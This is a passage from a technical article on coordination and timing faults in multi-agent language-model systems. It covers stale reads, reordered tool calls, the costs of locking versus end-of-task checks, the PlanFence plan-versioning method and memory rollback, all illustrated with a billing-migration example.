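Ju then classified 65 business workflows, of which 48 (74%) were monotonic. Of these, 39 needed no coordination and nine needed only the right order. The other 17 all involved dividing up something limited, such as a budget, staff or stock. A language model classified 42% of 13,417 tasks from a database of occupations as monotonic, ranging from 32% in management to 52% in the sciences. These shares depend on how one splits up a task. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category.

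To estimate the possible savings, let f be the share of tasks that need coordination, and let c be the cost of a coordinated task relative to an uncoordinated one. A group that coordinates everything then wastes this fraction of its spending:

(1 − f)(c − 1)/c

In Ju's simulations, coordination multiplied token use by 2.3 to 4.4. The resulting waste was 42–57% for the business workflows and 24–32% for the occupational tasks. These are upper limits, since few organisations coordinate every task equally.

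The simulations used ten tasks and three models, with an orchestrator that reconciled the agents' work in half of the runs. Without it, all three models failed every run of the four non-monotonic tasks, but their success rates were at or near 100% on most of the monotonic ones. This contrast comes partly from the experiment's design, because the uncoordinated agents saw only their own part of the task. For example, agents that divide a budget without seeing each other's shares will rarely arrive at the right total.

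The 74% figure also holds only if agents don't need to take anything back. Ju classifies a workflow by its design, but a withdrawal is the kind of feedback that makes a task non-monotonic. The billing migration runs in sequence from Reader to Planner to Operator, so it would count as monotonic until Reader discovers the test server. A builder can use Ju's classification to decide where agents may work without waiting, but should still provide for corrections in every workflow.

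### Four faults of timing

Language-model agents make timing problems worse because they are slow. A database may read a value and write a result within milliseconds, but an agent may take a minute to compose its answer, and other agents can change the value in the meantime. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) formally defines four such faults and gives computer-checked proofs that his detectors find them.

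| Fault | What happens | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes a result based on the old value | Planner reads P and starts writing D, Reader withdraws P, and Planner saves D |
| Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool that disappears before the agent can use it | Operator plans to test the job with a command that somebody then removes |
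| Causal cascade | A result stays in force after the system has cancelled a result it depends on | Planner cancels D, but the shutdown plan stays |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it chose | Operator orders "move the job, then shut down the link", and the link goes first |

Khan writes out stale generation with a trip that two agents are booking:

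| Time | Flight agent | Another agent | Trip date in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads the trip date | | 14 June |
| 1 | is still composing the booking | enters the user's new date | 21 June |
| 2 | books a flight for 14 June | | 21 June |

The formal definition requires that a second agent change the value between the first agent's read and its write (0 < 1 < 2), and that the new value differ from the one the first agent read. No component has malfunctioned, so nothing would appear in an error log.

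Tool calls that take effect in the wrong order can be just as hard to notice. Khan gave models a five-step job that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. The widely used LangGraph framework starts all the tool calls in one model reply at the same time, so the fastest finish first. GPT-4o mini put several steps in one reply in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. Llama 3.2 did this in two of 30 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never had the problem. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the rates are weak evidence about real systems. But in every reply with several calls, the conversation history listed the results in the correct order, so an auditor who read only the history would have missed the fault. Running the calls one after another removed the fault.

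The causal cascade is the familiar problem of a conclusion that stays in force after its only reason is withdrawn. Khan tested it with a planner, an executor that used the plan, and a supervisor that could retract the plan, in 200 sessions for each of three models. The supervisors retracted 120 plans. Without a safeguard, the executor's result stayed in force all 120 times. With software that recorded who had read what and cancelled dependent results, it never did. This follows from the software's design, but the drawback is that it cancels every result that involved reading the plan, even if other evidence would support it.

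Stale generation requires shared memory that several agents can change. Khan's detector found no cases in 600 recorded runs from existing agent systems, few of which shared data in this way. In tests with templates from popular frameworks, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 without one. A stale value doesn't always change a decision. When Khan gave a model the old and new values in turn and asked it to set a ticket's priority, the decision changed in 75% of 200 cases.

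### What prevention costs

There are two standard ways to prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent reserves a piece of data before reading it, and other agents have to wait or give up. With a check at the end, agents work without reserving anything, and the system rejects an agent's result if anything the agent read has changed by the time it tries to save. Khan compared the two methods on three workloads with GPT-4o, in 100 sessions each. The table shows how often stale generation occurred.

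| Workload | No safeguard | Locking | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner, then an executor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents handle a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% came from an agent that read an early version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything to memory. The check never ran because this version runs only when an agent writes. Planner could do the same by reading P and telling Operator that the job can move. A system that relies on such checks therefore has to check messages as well as memory writes.

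Locking raised the cost of the support-ticket workload by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect on the other two workloads. The check at the end added less, and its only clear increase was about 8% more tokens for the planner and executor. These averages don't account for lost work, though. With the editor and reviewer, both safeguards discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session, and the cost stayed low because nobody redid that work.

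A separate experiment with GPT-4o mini counted repeated work. Up to 16 agents competed for the same data, and the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of results that the system rejected. Rejecting 10% of results would increase token use by about 11%, and rejecting half would increase it by about 54%. The check therefore adds few tokens when agents rarely conflict, but a claim that changes every few seconds could make them redo their work repeatedly.

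### New facts, old plans

Khan's safeguards monitor an agent while it reads and writes, but agents also store plans that a different agent may pick up days later. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) describe a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer cancels, and the system records the cancellation but doesn't change the plan. Another agent then loads the plan and the order record and ships the order. Both are the latest versions, so a check for outdated memory finds nothing wrong.

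To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows with five agents, all using Qwen3.5-35B, in which a requirement could change after planning. The acting agent had an old copy of the requirement in only three runs. In 15, it had the new requirement but took the wrong action from the old plan. In 10, it also had the new requirement and an old plan, but acted correctly. The last two runs had an up-to-date plan.

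Their remedy, a program called PlanFence, compares three versions of each fact: the one the plan used, the one the acting agent holds, and the one the fact's owner has now. Here is how it would work for the shutdown S, where P10 and P11 are versions 10 and 11 of the record about P.

1. Planner stores the plan "shut down the version-1 link", and its software attaches the labels of the records it used, here P10. The builder has also specified that the shutdown depends on the record about P.
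2. Reader withdraws P, which creates P11. Nobody changes the plan.
3. Operator loads the plan and is about to run the shutdown command. PlanFence holds the command and notes that Operator's own copy of the record is P11.
4. It follows the labels back from the plan until it reaches a version of the record about P, and finds P10. If the plan rested on a note about D, and that note rested on P10, PlanFence would follow both links. If it found no version, or two different ones, it would block the command.
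5. It asks Reader's store for the current version and gets P11.
6. It lets the command run only if all three versions match. Here the plan's version is different, so PlanFence requests a new plan. If Operator's copy had been out of date, PlanFence would have fetched the current one first.
7. Operator makes a new plan based on P11, and PlanFence repeats steps 3 to 6. If the versions still don't match, it blocks the command.

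The new plan should leave the link running, unless Operator can base the shutdown on the successful trial call T. PlanFence requests a new plan in both cases, because it compares versions and doesn't check whether the conclusion still holds. A network of justifications would have kept S without asking anyone, but PlanFence needs only the labels of the records that went into the plan. PlanFence still depends on the builder to list the records that matter. If the new plan relies on T and the builder hasn't listed the trial call's record, nobody will check whether that record has changed.

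The most informative experiment kept the same checking program, S-Bus, and varied only the information available to it. When one session both planned and acted, S-Bus caught all 30 changes of requirement. When a different session inherited the plan, S-Bus caught none, because that session had never read the old requirement. S-Bus caught all 30 again once the researchers supplied the versions the plan had used, which showed that the problem was the missing record of those versions, not the checker's logic. PlanFence obtained the versions from the plan itself and caught 29, and the remaining trial failed at start-up.

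PlanFence and a central shared store each completed all 30 live tasks in which a requirement changed once after planning. Agents that refreshed their memory only after choosing an action completed none. A fairer comparison refreshed the acting agent's memory before it chose. Its first action was then right in 28 of the 30 tasks, but it still completed none, because a later auditor agent was working from the old requirement and issued a wrong repair each time. PlanFence avoided this by passing the checked facts on to the auditor. A builder who updates Operator but not the agent that reviews Operator's work could see the same failure.

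PlanFence doesn't guarantee a sensible plan. In another test, two of 30 recorded decisions were wrong although they rested on current facts. It also allows only one new plan, so frequent changes can stop the work. When the relevant fact changed twice a second on average and making a new plan took two seconds, both PlanFence and the central store blocked all 30 actions. When only an unrelated fact changed at that rate, both completed all 30.

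Asking the owner before an action adds delay. Another method is to announce every change to every agent, so that each can check plans against its own copy. Chen and colleagues measured both methods on a simulated mobile network with five agents. The table shows the typical delay per protected action, in milliseconds.

| Changes per protected action | Announce every change | Central service | PlanFence |
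|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68 | 151 | 177 |
| 1 | 230 | 358 | 311 |
| 4 | 511 | 630 | 257 |
| 16 | 1,411 | 1,234 | 265 |

The delay from announcements grows with the number of changes, while PlanFence checks for changes only when an agent is ready to act. Chen and colleagues suggest announcing changes if there is at most one per action, and checking otherwise. The billing group will probably have few changes for each shutdown, so announcements would be faster, but waiting a quarter of a second is acceptable before cutting a live link. It also makes sense to check only the listed facts. With 128 shared records and one listed fact, doing so reduced the data sent per action from 81.7 to 8.1 KiB. With eight records, all of them listed, it saved nothing.

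### Removing a claim and undoing its effects

PlanFence stops Operator from acting on the old plan, but it doesn't clean up what agents have already written or done because of P. Tools for that are rare. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and sorted them by what they do with stored information. Far more of this research deals with collecting and retrieving information than with correcting or removing it:

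- Updating: researchers have studied how to revise a stored item, but not how to carry the revision through to everything that depends on it. An agent may correct its entry for P and leave D untouched.
- Forgetting: deletion usually means that searches no longer return an item, not that the system has erased it. P could survive in a summary that an agent wrote before the deletion.
- Rollback: this means restoring earlier information and repairing the decisions based on it, and the survey calls it "the rarest capability".

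Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census, and it includes benchmarks and background works as well as memory systems. The numbers therefore don't measure what share of commercial products can roll back a change, but they do suggest that a builder shouldn't expect a standard memory library to do it. To roll back a change, the system has to record which stored items each action relied on and, where possible, how to reverse the action. If Operator's log shows that the shutdown relied on P10, withdrawing P10 can at least raise an alarm about the shutdown.

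### How much to lock

The most cautious design locks each record while an agent is using it, so that no other agent can change it. With the billing agents, Reader couldn't withdraw P while Planner was composing D. The lock would keep the records consistent by delaying a correction that the group needs quickly.

Locks work best when agents compete for something limited, like the budgets and staff in Ju's 17 non-monotonic workflows. If two agents want the last maintenance window, a lock can decide who gets it, because the window belongs to whichever agent the system assigns it to. But a lock on P doesn't make the payment service accept version 2; it only prevents anyone from recording otherwise until Operator has finished.

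At the other extreme, agents can carry on without waiting and resolve disagreements when messages arrive. This suits drafts, notes and cost estimates, which are easy to correct. Agents still need to record which claims have been withdrawn and pass on where their claims came from, or the disagreements may persist.

A middle option is to let agents disagree while they plan, and have them check with the owner of each fact just before an action that they can't undo. A fact can still change between the check and the action. In one of Chen and colleagues' trials, a fact changed about nine milliseconds after the owner's answer arrived, before the action took effect. The longer this gap, the greater the risk. If Reader corrects its record of P once a week on average, the chance of a correction during a one-second gap is about one in 600,000. If the shutdown takes ten minutes after the check, the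 chance is about one in 1,000.

A builder can reduce the risk further by splitting the action into two steps. Operator could first switch off the version-1 link in a way it can reverse within seconds, then delete the link's credentials a week later, checking P again before each step. If a withdrawal arrived during that week, the company would have a short interruption instead of losing its only working connection.
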